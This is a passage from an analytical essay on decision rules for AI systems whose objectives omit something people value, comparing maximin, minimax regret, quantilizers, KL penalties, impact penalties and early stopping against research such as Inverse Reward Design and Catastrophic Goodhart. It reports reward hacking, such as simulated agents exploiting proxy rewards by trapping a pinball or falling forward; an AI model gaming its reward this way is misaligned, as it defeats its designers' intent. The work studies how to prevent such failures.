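Maximin selects growing both goods, which is clearly the right answer here, but only because 1 − 1/M is one of the candidates. Suppose the designers never think of y and worry only about how quickly people tire of x, so that their candidates are x − 1 and ln x. Maximising x scores 19 and 3.0, while growing both scores 9 and 2.3. Maximin now selects maximising x, because neither candidate gives y any value.

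Even with the right candidates, maximin can sacrifice a lot of expected utility. Suppose that including y lowers utility by one unit under either function, so that growing both goods scores 8 if y is perfectly substitutable and −0.1 if it is essential. Maximin would then leave the world alone, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 0.1. Designers who maximised expected utility would grow both goods if their credence that y is essential were between about 0.4% and 98.8%. Below that range they would maximise x, and above it they would leave the world alone.

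### A candidate set that contains the truth

Designers may not have to name every omitted value. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the objective it receives as evidence about what its designer wants, and interpret that evidence in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function in a world of dirt and grass, and doesn't consider that the robot might meet lava.

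They describe each route by a list of features φ, such as how much dirt and grass it crosses, and score it as w·φ, where w gives a weight to each feature. If Alice's true weights are w, they assume that the probability of her writing down the proxy weights v is roughly proportional to

exp(κ w·φ(v)),

where φ(v) is the list of average features that the robot collects in the test world when it pursues v, and κ measures how good Alice is at choosing a proxy. The test world has no lava, so the lava entry in φ(v) is zero whatever v is. The true weight on lava therefore has no effect on which proxy she writes down, and her proxy is no evidence about it. A robot that reasons this way remains as uncertain about lava as it was before she wrote anything.

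The robot then samples several lists of weights from its beliefs and takes the route whose worst score across the sample is highest. If a shortcut over lava saves 2 points of travel, and the sampled scores for crossing the lava range from −5 to +5, the shortcut's worst case is −3, so the robot goes round.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. In the easier tests, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. In the harder ones, it received only 50 numbers for each square, and the designer built the reward from examples of dirt, grass and target squares. In both kinds of test, the cautious planner touched lava in a smaller share of runs than a robot that took the reward literally. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a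 classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, because it could label lava as a target.

These were toy problems, but they show that a designer can forget lava altogether and still get a robot that avoids it. The robot needs sensors that register something unusual about lava, and a set of reward functions that includes one penalising it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the second requirement, saying that if the robot recorded terrain only as colour values, probably no function in their set would represent the true reward well. Likewise, if none of a recommender's data reflects well-being, no reward function built from those data can penalise a decline in it.

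Their candidates are also linear, so each unit of y is worth the same however little y is left. With a weight of ½ on x, a linear function would need a weight of about 232 on y to reproduce the loss of 223 from maximising x. Each unit of y would then be worth about 465 units of x, even at the starting point, where people trade the two goods one for one. A set of linear candidates that fits everyday choices would therefore leave out every function that makes y essential, unless the designers added a feature such as "almost no y left".

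### A limit on the set

Widening the set of candidates makes it more likely to include the truth, but also more likely to include one that gives a low score to whatever the designers want to do. This already happens on a small scale in Lavaland. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, describes the planner as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the candidates. The reward for unfamiliar terrain varies widely whether the terrain is good or bad, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

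In the extreme case, maximin gives no guidance. Suppose that leaving the world alone scores 0 under every candidate, and that for every candidate u the set also contains its opposite, −u. An option that scores +5 under u scores −5 under −u, so no option can have a worst case above 0, which is the worst case of leaving the world alone. The candidates don't need to be exact opposites. It is enough for every other option to score below 0 under at least one candidate, and almost any option that involves moving earth would do so under a candidate that values the pebbles on the beach.

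Designers therefore have to exclude some candidates, and the obvious reason to exclude one is that it is implausible. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised AI agent that does this. The agent ranks its hypotheses about the world by credence and keeps the most probable ones until their combined credence exceeds a chosen threshold, β. It then acts on the worst case among those it has kept.

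If β is 95%, a 4% credence that y is essential has no influence on the choice, while a 6% credence can determine it. The trimmed mean produced the same kind of jump. As with the simplest rule for ignoring small probabilities, the outcome can also depend on how finely the designers divide up the hypotheses. Szabo and colleagues proved that without a limit like β, maximin is as fanatical as expected value. But adding one means the designers again rely on the credences they turned to maximin to avoid.

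Designers could instead admit only candidates that resemble the proxy objective. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) measures the difference between two reward functions as an angle, which is zero when both rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. The paper also derives a training method that maximises worst-case reward when the true reward is uncertain. But a small limit on this angle could exclude the candidates that matter most here, because a function that makes y essential reverses the proxy's ranking of extreme outcomes.

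In their experiments, which used small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards, optimising a proxy harder eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of cases. Designers who follow maximin give up some gains in the other cases too. The figure is weak evidence about real omissions, since nobody chooses a proxy at random, but it suggests that the worst case may be uncommon.

### A reference point and a common scale

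Adding a constant to one candidate utility function does not change which option maximises expected utility, but it can change which option maximin selects. If 300 is added to 1 − 1/M, that function gives 300 for leaving the world alone, 77 for maximising x and 300.9 for growing both. Each option's lowest score then comes from the plain average, which gives 0, 9 and 9 respectively. Maximin now rates maximising x as highly as growing both, even though adding a constant does not change the preferences a utility function represents.

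Designers can remove this freedom by choosing a reference point and giving it a score of zero under every candidate. But the reference point then has a large advantage. In the earlier case, growing both goods scores 8 or −0.1 relative to leaving the world alone. If leaving the world alone is the reference point, maximin selects it, because growing both has a worst case of −0.1. If growing both is the reference point, leaving the world alone scores −8 or +0.1, so maximin selects growing both. With two options, maximin selects the reference point unless the other option scores above zero under every candidate.

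Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem in their planner and compared three solutions:

- **The starting state.** The robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure about the reward.
- **Typical behaviour in training.** The robot falls back on routes with the same mix of features that it would have collected in the training world.
- **The other available routes.** The robot looks for a route that compares well with the alternatives under every candidate.

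Typical behaviour in training worked best in their preliminary tests. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which usually let the robot find a familiar kind of route, and they expect the best choice to vary with the situation. A system that changes the world as much as the one in the running example may have no familiar behaviour to fall back on.

Their tests also compared two ways for the planner to take the worst case. It can use the single list of weights that is worst for a whole route, or the worst list at each step separately. The second method is more pessimistic, because it may combine penalties that no single utility function contains, but it was considerably more reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the planner has only a limited sample of weights, which may include one list that penalises lava and another that penalises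 some other hazard, but none that penalises both.

Once the designers have fixed the zero, they don't need a common scale to compare any option with the reference point. If maximising x is worse than leaving the world alone under 1 − 1/M, it is still worse after they multiply that function by a thousand or a thousandth. But the scale matters when they choose between two improvements. Suppose one design produces 18 units of x and 2 of y, and another produces 9 of each because treating the goods equally wastes two units.

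| Scale factor k | 18 of x and 2 of y | 9 of each |
|---|---|---|
| Score under (x + y)/2 − 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Score under k(1 − 1/M), k = 1 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Score under k(1 − 1/M), k = 10 | 8.3 | 8.9 |
| Worst case, k = 1 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Worst case, k = 10 | 8.3 | 8 |

Maximin selects the equal split when k is 1 and the unequal split when k is 10. Designers who adopt maximin because they think utility functions are incomparable can therefore use it to reject options, but often not to choose the best of those that remain.

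The justification for maximin has the same problem. Gilboa and Schmeidler assume people know how good each outcome is and are unsure only about the facts. To apply their theorem to uncertain values, designers have to treat each candidate utility function as a possible fact. One of the theorem's assumptions then refers to gambles whose utility is the same under every candidate, which is meaningless unless the candidates share a scale.

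### A safe default

The fallback throughout the example has been to leave the world alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a result that seems to make this the only acceptable choice. They extend their model so that people can intervene at regular intervals, either by giving the robot a new proxy objective or by switching it off. They show that the maximin policy is to switch the robot off immediately, which yields a utility of zero (Proposition 3).

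The worst case in this proposition concerns how the robot behaves. People's utility function is fixed and known. The designers know only that the robot will increase the proxy objective, not how. It might raise an attribute in the objective at a rate of ε while lowering an omitted one at a rate of 1/ε. If ε is 0.001, the robot destroys 1,000 units of the omitted attribute for every 0.001 units it adds to the other. For any period of operation, however short, some ε is small enough to leave people worse off.

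Uncertainty about utility functions does not lead to the same conclusion. In the running example, maximin selected growing both goods because the designers knew what that option would produce, and it had an acceptable value under every candidate utility function. Proposition 3 applies when designers cannot rely on the system to produce any particular outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsatisfying and unsurprising. They then assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the attributes in its objective. Under this assumption, a recommender could reduce diversity only to increase revenue.

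Switching the system off is also safe only if the world stays as it is. If y might collapse without the system, as in the earlier example, the worst case for switching off is −999, compared with −223 for maximising x. If those are the only two options, maximin selects the proxy objective, even if the chance of collapse is one in a billion.

A person who takes over can be a better default than an off switch. Cohen and Hutter give their agent a mentor, which is a human or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent calculates the best worst-case value it can achieve by itself. It also samples a plausible hypothesis about the world and another about how the mentor behaves, and uses them to estimate the value the mentor would achieve. If that estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero, the agent lets the mentor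 choose.

Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent's performance eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and that the probability that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero. They also prove that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor causes it first. They summarise this last result as respecting precedent.

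The proof of the third result explains how the agent can avoid disasters that nobody has described. For any event E, consider a hypothesis that agrees with the truth in every respect until E happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. As long as E has not happened, no observation can count against this hypothesis any more than against the truth. If the agent's set of hypotheses includes it, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The chance that the agent ever breaks the precedent is at most

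(1 − β)/v,

where v is the agent's initial credence in the hypothesis.

This guarantee helps protect omitted values. The amount of y has never fallen below half its lowest recorded level, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not cause such a fall, even if its reward doesn't include y. But the agent will probably also avoid causing anything else that has never happened, including the first cure for a disease and the first disturbance of the pebbles. The required pessimism can also be extreme. If v is one in a million, keeping the chance below 1% means leaving out no more than one hundred-millionth of the agent's total credence.

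The agent can do better than its mentor, mainly by choosing better among familiar options and much less by trying something new. In one example, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two familiar actions, one worth 1 and the other worth ½, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

The guarantee assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the truth, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that people trust the mentor not to cause the disaster. It also sets no limit on how long the agent takes to match the mentor. Most importantly, the calculations are intractable, so nobody could run the agent as defined except with a very simple set of hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations would keep its safety properties. They also cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which a much cruder form of worst-case learning did more harm than good.

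### The safe minimum standard

Conservation economists have argued for decades about a similar rule, the safe minimum standard proposed by S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup, under which society keeps enough of a living resource to avoid losing it irreversibly. Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, applies it to the California condor, which then had a population of about 50. Its last major nesting area was also a promising site for oil and gas, and drilling there would almost certainly have wiped out the species. Nobody could say what the condor might be worth to later generations. Bishop points out that some American states once paid bounties for horseshoe crabs, which medical researchers later found useful for detecting bacterial toxins.

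The standard protects the species itself, so nobody has to foresee how people will use it. This makes the standard less demanding than a list of candidate utility functions. But somebody still has to know that the species exists, and Bishop cites an estimate that 8.5 million of the earth's 10 million species and subspecies remained undiscovered.

Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, bases the standard on game theory but says society should avoid extinction only if the social costs are not unacceptably large. He treats the acceptable level as a question of fairness between generations. Maximin has no such exception. Adding one makes the rule much easier to accept, but people then have to decide how much to give up to save a species, the kind of judgement a worst-case rule was meant to replace.

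The link to game theory turned out to be weak. *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard* (Ready and Bishop, 1991) compares two equally plausible ways of describing the decision as a game against nature. Minimising the worst loss favours preservation in one and extinction in the other. The paper concludes that the standard is intuitively appealing but that game theory cannot justify it. *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations of the safe minimum standard* (Palmini, 1999) argues that it can.

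A made-up case shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose preserving a plant causes a loss of 10 units, an untreated disease causes a loss of 100, and the plant may provide a cure.

| What people are unsure about | Worst loss if they preserve the plant | Worst loss if it dies out |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the disease will come (the plant certainly cures it) | 10 | 100 |
| Whether the plant cures the disease (which will certainly come) | 110 | 100 |

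In the first row, preserving the plant protects against the worst case, so under the worst-case rule we should preserve it. In the second, the worst case is that the disease comes and the plant is useless. Preservation would then only add expense, so under the same rule we should let the plant die out, even if it is 99% likely to contain the cure.

Maximin could lead AI designers to make the same mistake about safeguards. Suppose y is certainly essential, utility is 1 − 1/M, and a rival will run the system whatever the designers do. The designers can add a safeguard that lowers utility by half a unit whether or not it works, but makes the system grow both goods if it does. With the safeguard, utility rises by 0.4 if it works and falls by 223.5 if it fails. Without it, utility falls by 223. Maximin rules out the safeguard because it makes the worst case half a unit worse. But if the safeguard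 works 99% of the time, the expected loss is about 1.8 with it and 223 without it.

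## Can a less extreme rule give enough protection?

Maximin can give up a large possible gain to avoid a small possible loss. Several rules are less cautious than maximin but more cautious than expected value. Some put less weight on the worst case over a list of candidate utility functions. Others don't need a list, because they keep the system close to behaviour that people already trust.

### Regret and the worst tenth

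An option's regret under a candidate utility function is the amount by which it falls short of the best option under that function. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. For candidates u in C, it minimises

max [u(best option under u) − u(a)], taken over all u in C.

Conditional value at risk uses credences to average an option's worst results, up to a total credence of w, and ignores the rest. The table compares the three options with w set to one tenth, assuming that growing both goods lowers utility by one unit.

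| Option | y substitutable | y essential | Largest regret | Worst tenth, 1% credence in "essential" | Worst tenth, 10% credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximise x | 9 | −223 | 223 | −14 | −223 |
| Grow both | 8 | −0.1 | 1 | 7.2 | −0.1 |

Minimax regret selects growing both, which seems right. Conditional value at risk, which here averages the worst tenth of results, agrees at a credence of 1%, but above about 9.9% it leaves the world alone, as maximin does. With two possible results, averaging the worst tenth is the same as multiplying the credence in the bad one by ten (up to 100%) and then taking the expected value. This lowers the break-even credence between maximising x and leaving the world alone from 4% to 0.4%.

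Minimax regret does not depend on credences. If the only options are running the system and leaving the world alone, it compares the gain G with the loss D, as expected value would at a credence of 50%. Under ln M the gain of 9 exceeds the loss of 5.4, so minimax regret favors running the system, even if the credence that y is essential is 99%. Maximin favors leaving the world alone.

Adding a constant to a candidate doesn't affect regret, which is an advantage over maximin. Multiplying a candidate by a constant does, so the rule still needs a common scale. The choice can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose we add an expensive design that would score −20 if y is substitutable and +5 if it is essential. The largest regret from maximising x rises from 5.4 to 10.4, while the largest regret from leaving the system off stays at 9. Minimax regret now favours leaving the system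 off, even though the new design has the highest maximum regret of the three options.

Neither rule helps with fanaticism. Conditional value at risk averages only the worst cases, which a trimmed mean would drop. In the earlier example with five values of η and a floor of one millionth, it raises the loss from 50,204 to about 501,000. If the expected loss is infinite, the average over the worst tenth is infinite too.

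### A smooth minimum

A smooth minimum gives low scores extra weight without ignoring the others. One version, with credence p_i in candidate u_i, scores an option as

−(1/α) ln(Σ p_i e^(−αu_i)).

As α approaches zero, the score approaches the expected value, and as α grows, it approaches the lowest u_i. In the running example under 1 − 1/M, the break-even credence is 3.5% when α is 0.001, 1.0% when α is 0.01, and about one in eight billion when α is 0.1. Changing the unit of utility has the same effect as changing α, so a value of α has no definite meaning until designers fix the common scale.

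This version ranks options exactly as the expected value of −e^(−αu) would, so it is expected utility with more aversion to risk, and it makes an unlimited loss even steeper. For example, if u is ln M and α is 1, then −e^(−u) is −1/M. The smoothing therefore turns ln M, the milder of the two unbounded functions, into −1/M, the more severe one.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) defines a smooth maximum as a weighted average in which the weights rise exponentially with the scores. Reversing the sign in the exponent gives a smooth minimum, but raising one of an option's scores can then lower its combined score. For example, with α at 1 and equal credences, scores of 0 and 1 combine to 0.27, while scores of 0 and 5 combine to 0.03.

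Stuart Armstrong, who writes on AI alignment, puts the minimum inside the utility function instead. In his essay *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, an AI agent divides a budget of 1,000 among 1,005 variables. The agent knows five that people care about. People also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent can't tell which. If it maximises only the known five, it spends 200 on each, raises each to about 14 (the square root of 200), and leaves the rest at zero. Some of the unknown variables are "stiff", meaning they need 40 times as much investment to reach the same level.

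Suppose 40 variables are stiff and all returns follow a square root. If utility is the average of the 105 variables that matter, the agent does best by raising the five known ones to about 8.3, the ordinary unknown ones to 0.8 and the stiff ones to 0.02. If utility is the lowest of the 105, the agent brings all 1,005 variables to about 0.62, because at least one stiff variable almost certainly matters. The stiff variables are then about 30 times higher than under the average, and the five known ones are more than 90% lower. Armstrong suggests that a soft minimum would allow less conservative trade-offs.

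The minimum assumes that every value is essential, since it is the limit of the formula for M as r approaches −∞. Armstrong's later essay *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* argues that anyone with a good reason to use a minimum can build that reason into their candidate utility functions and then maximise expected utility, which also lets them trade the protection off against other gains. But the essay concedes that the problem remains if the candidates miss some of the key variables.

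### Can a mixture of proxies go wrong too?

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objects in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that a weighted mixture of slightly wrong objectives is itself slightly wrong. The mixture may withstand more optimisation than any of its parts, but enough optimisation could still break it.

Giving the true utility function a substantial weight doesn't prevent this. The weight sets the rate at which the system trades that function off against the others, but doesn't reserve resources for it. If an outcome is good enough under the other candidates, the system may push the true utility as low as it can go. Demski first estimates that the true function needs a weight above one half to be sure of any consideration. In a discussion of the essay, he imagines a system that assigns 50% probability to people wanting paperclips and 50% to their wanting staples. If an object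 that serves as both takes more material than either alone, the system may gamble and make only one kind.

Armstrong replies that the one-half figure applies only if utility is roughly linear in resources. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) examines how diminishing returns change the best choice. As in the earlier case with two goods, even a good with 1% credence gets a share of the resources if its value is logarithmic. Candidates that make y essential can therefore protect it even when they have low weight.

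This answers the part of Demski's objection about weights, but it doesn't help if the true utility function is missing from the list. Demski doubts that people have a single true utility function, and thinks that greater certainty about utility justifies more optimisation but never an unlimited amount. Armstrong's 1,005 variables include everything people care about because he wrote the list, and he calls making such a list an important challenge.

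### Tests of soft and hard minimums

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, tested softened minimums in four small grid worlds. In one, an agent carries bottles along a corridor and sometimes drops and breaks one. It receives one reward for delivering bottles and another for avoiding damage. Smith and colleagues compared an older method, which uses a threshold, with four ways of transforming the two rewards and adding them together. They repeated each test with one of the rewards multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100, and measured average performance over 5,000 training episodes.

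One method sums 1 − e^(−x) over the two rewards x, which ranks actions the same way as the logarithmic smooth minimum with α = 1 and equal credences. When the delivery reward was made a hundred times larger, the method's score fell from 4.61 to −16.27 in the world with breakable bottles, and from 3.20 to −27.93 in a world where the agent should close doors behind it.

A second method uses 1 − e^(−x) for negative rewards and ln(1 + x) for positive ones. It scored 5.57 with breakable bottles, compared with 2.55 for the threshold method. Its score was still 5.38 when the delivery reward was a hundred times larger, but fell to −4.33 when the damage reward was a hundred times larger. No method was clearly best overall, and the scale of the rewards mattered at least as much as the choice of rule. All the methods learned the tasks about equally well in the end.

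Strict maximin can cause "decision paralysis" when there are many objectives. To deal with this, Smith and colleagues suggest that the agent ask a human whenever the cautious rule blocks an action that a plain sum would choose and no other usable plan is left.

Language models provide a more practical test. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict people's ratings and the language model then learns to score highly on it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains several reward models and combines their scores in three ways:

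- **Mean.** The average score, which a single faulty model can inflate.
- **Worst case.** The lowest score.
- **Uncertainty-weighted.** The average minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The argument for the worst case is that the language model can exploit an error only if every reward model makes it. Suppose each of five reward models has a 20% chance of overrating a harmful reply. If their errors are independent, all five overrate it about once in 3,000 cases, but if the errors come from a gap in the ratings they all learned from, this may happen 20% of the time. An omitted value is such a gap, because ratings in which y never varied give the reward models no evidence about y.

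The variance penalty can also reject an improvement. If three models score one reply 5, 5 and 5 and another 12, 5 and 5, no model gives the first a higher score. But with λ at 0.5, the penalized score is 5 for the first reply and 1.9 for the second.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the computation an ensemble needs by giving the reward models a shared network with a separate final layer for each, and takes the minimum of their scores. It also cites a finding that ensembles work better when their members are pretrained separately from different random starting points, so sharing a network may make the models' errors more alike. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) still uses the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules as baselines for a newer technique, but this is not evidence that the rules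 protect values missing from the ratings.

### Sampling from trusted behaviour

Jessica Taylor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers, which do not need candidate utility functions. A quantilizer starts from a trusted policy, such as a list of plans that competent people would make, with a probability for each. It ranks these plans by the proxy objective and picks one at random from the best fraction q. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), if q is 0.01, a quantilizer's expected loss is at most 100 times that of the trusted policy.

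The proof is short. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a under the trusted policy, and c(a) its hidden cost, which is never negative. Restricting the choice to the best fraction q can raise the probability of any plan to at most D(a)/q. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most

Σ [D(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) × (expected hidden cost of the trusted policy).

The proof holds for any kind of loss, including one nobody has thought of. In the running example, suppose people would choose the plan that reduces y to its minimum once in a million times. A maximiser of x chooses it every time and loses 223. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 chooses it at most once in 10,000 times, so its expected loss is at most about 0.02. But if people would choose that plan once in a thousand times, the limit on the expected loss is about 22, which is more than the system could gain.

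*Explained simply quantilizers* describes an easier method that is almost as good as quantilization: sample N plans and take the best. With N at 100, the probability of any plan is again at most 100 times its original value. It also says that no method gives a better guarantee than quantilization if all we know about the hidden cost is that its expected value under the trusted policy is limited.

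That condition sets no limit if the trusted policy's expected loss is infinite. Suppose people have a one in a million chance of causing a collapse, and beliefs about the floor are those in the St Petersburg example. The expected loss under their policy is then infinite, and so is a hundred times that loss. Judging them by expected value also gives no reason to trust them.

Hidden benefits cause another difficulty. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that if hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only copying the trusted policy has a guarantee. Suppose people choose two plans equally often, one with a hidden benefit of N and the other with a hidden loss of N, so on average they lose nothing. If the plan with the hidden loss scores better on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = ½ always picks it and loses N, however large N is.

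The guarantee also weakens when a system makes many decisions. If ten successive choices can together cause a disaster and q is 0.1 each time, the probability of that sequence can rise by a factor of 10^10. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions by assuming that costs are independent. The loss of a species or the collapse of a culture would often violate this assumption, because each step does little harm until the last of the species or culture is gone.

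Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks where the proxy reward was wrong. The quantilizers learned from human demonstrations, with 901 runs of a car that has to climb out of a valley, 3,835 of a hopping robot, and 380 of a pinball game. Systems trained to maximise the proxy exploited it in all three tasks. The car stayed on one hill to keep its position far to the right, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers did better than these maximisers in every task. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q at 0.01, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Much of the protection came from copying people, and there was little sign that the extra optimisation was worth adding.

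### Staying close on average

RLHF also keeps a system close to a trusted policy, but less strictly. Developers usually subtract a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a new policy P and a trusted policy Q is

Σ P(a) ln[P(a)/Q(a)].

The system then maximises the proxy reward minus β times this divergence. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that this penalty can fail to make up for errors in the reward. They treat the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no divergence, yet achieve no more true utility than the trusted policy.

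For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. A policy can raise the chance of a reward above one million from 10^−18 to 10^−5. This adds at least 10 to the expected reward, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 because the policy behaves normally almost all the time. If the chance of a reward above t were e^(−t) instead, raising the chance of a reward above one million to 10^−5 would give a divergence of about 10.

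A limit on KL divergence constrains only an average, so it allows one rare action to become 10^13 times more likely. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 could make that action at most 100 times more likely. This matters for essential values because the theorem also applies to losses. If the trusted policy's losses are heavy-tailed, some policies that diverge very little from it have arbitrarily large expected losses. A quantilizer's expected loss stays bounded if the trusted policy's expected loss is finite.

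Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and true utility are both light-tailed and independent, and true utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise true utility as far as one likes. They checked two open reward models, partly with 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings from a language model, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. An automated search for extreme cases also found no way to exploit the reward at low divergence. Using the search's best string 1% of the time would add less than 0.03 to the expected reward, at a divergence of more than 13.

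These findings don't show that the penalty works for omitted values. The independence assumption probably fails, since a system often raises its proxy score by using up something people care about. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence explains why earlier experiments found harm from over-optimisation even though reward models look light-tailed. However, their main theorem proves only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them. A bounded reward would rule out such policies, but it would also hide differences between large losses.

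### Holding other things fixed

A more direct approach is to stop the system from changing the attributes its objective omits. In Proposition 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the proxy is people's true utility calculated with every omitted attribute at its starting level. If the system keeps those attributes at that level, the proxy equals true utility in every state it reaches, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

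In the running example, keeping y constant at 1 lets the system raise x to 19. If y is perfectly substitutable, people gain 9, the same as from growing both goods. If y is essential, they gain about 0.77 under 1 − 1/M, compared with 0.9 from growing both. The system achieves most of the possible gain in either case, and designers don't need to know the elasticity, their credences or a common scale. They do need to know that y exists and how to keep it constant, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is hard when the omitted attributes form a large and unknown set.

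Designers might therefore penalise all changes to the world. Suppose the system maximises

x − λ(|x − 1| + |y − 1|).

Moving a unit from y to x and using new resources to add a unit of x both gain 1, but the first incurs a penalty of 2λ and the second a penalty of λ. The system still drives y to its floor if λ is below ½, and does nothing if λ is above 1. Between those values it grows x and leaves y alone, as the designers want. But if their sensors register only a thousandth of any change in y, the useful range of λ shrinks to between about 0.999 and 1.

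The penalty also needs a baseline. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to compare the world with how it would be if the AI system had never existed. If y would have collapsed without the system, this penalty discourages the system from saving it. Comparing the world with its starting state avoids that problem, but makes the system resist changes that would have happened anyway, including good ones.

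### Stopping early

If a system adds resources first and only then shifts them away from y, the damage comes late, as in the running example, so a system that stopped in time would do no net harm.

Karwowski and colleagues work out when to stop optimising a proxy reward if designers can limit the angle θ between it and the true reward. They describe behaviour by how often the system takes each action in each situation. In these terms, every reward function is linear, and the possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces. If θ is below 90°, moving straight towards a higher proxy reward also raises the true reward at first. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

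The rule is to stop training once the proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times the fastest possible rate. The threshold is about 17% of that rate when θ is 10° and 50% when θ is 30°. At 90°, training never starts. The stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any point along the training path.

The rule was tested on the same small environments in which 19.3% of cases had shown a drop in true reward. These included grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, random environments with up to 512 states, and branching trees, and they produced 30,400 data points. Early stopping prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Losses were smaller when the angle was small.

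Karwowski and colleagues also derive a training objective for finding the policy with the best worst case among all policies, not just those along one path. It subtracts a penalty for the part of the behaviour that doesn't point in the proxy's direction. The penalty is proportional to tan θ, which is about 0.18 at 10° and 5.7 at 80°. Their main experiments evaluate early stopping, so they provide little evidence about how well this objective works in practice.

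Both methods depend on the angle θ. If θ is larger than the designers think, early stopping may do as much harm as ordinary optimisation. An omitted value makes θ hard to estimate, because the proxy and the true reward can agree closely in every case the designers have checked and diverge only when little of that value is left.

### What each rule needs

| Rule | What designers must know in advance | What they give up |
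|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | Candidates, a common scale and the full list of options | Any use of credences |
| Conditional value at risk | Candidates, credences, a common scale and the fraction w | Gains outside the worst cases |
| Smooth minimum | Candidates, credences, a common scale and the sharpness α | Some gains under the likelier candidates |
| Lowest score in an ensemble | Ratings that reveal the omission to at least one model | Good results that one model underrates |
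| Quantilizer | A trusted policy with a low expected hidden cost | Plans that people would almost never make |
| KL penalty | A trusted policy, and errors that are light-tailed and independent | Some proxy reward |
| Holding omitted values fixed | Which values to hold, how to measure them and a baseline | Improvements in those values |
| Early stopping | An upper limit on the angle θ | 10% to 44% of the reward in tests |

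If designers can name y and measure it, holding it fixed is the best of these rules in the running example, since it gives up only about 0.13 units if y is essential and nothing if y is perfectly substitutable. If they can't name it, the first three rules give it no protection, but a quantilizer can still protect it if the people it copies rarely destroy y. Designers can also combine the two approaches by holding fixed whatever they can name and choosing among human plans for the rest. This works least well for large changes that people have never attempted, because there are no human plans to copy.

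## Does it help if the system can learn what was left out?

So far, the designers have made one choice that they could not change. In practice, they can often wait, revise the objective or stop the system later, and the system may be able to ask people what they want. These options help only if someone learns that y matters before it is all gone.

### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry (1974), working separately, studied choices where one option is irreversible and better information will arrive later. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that could become farmland. The benefits of farming are fairly predictable, but nobody yet knows what the forest's genes and ecological services are worth. Keeping the forest for now preserves the choice between the two uses, which clearing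 it would eliminate.

The designers in the running example are in a similar position. Running the system gains 9 if y is perfectly substitutable and loses 223 if y is essential and utility is 1 − 1/M. Suppose their credence that y is essential is 10%, and they will learn for certain after one period whether it is. Running the system now changes expected utility by 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 223, or about −14. Never running it leaves utility unchanged. If they wait and then run it only if y is substitutable, the expected change is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0, or about +8.

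Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. The value of the information is

E[max(run, leave)] − max(E[run], E[leave]),

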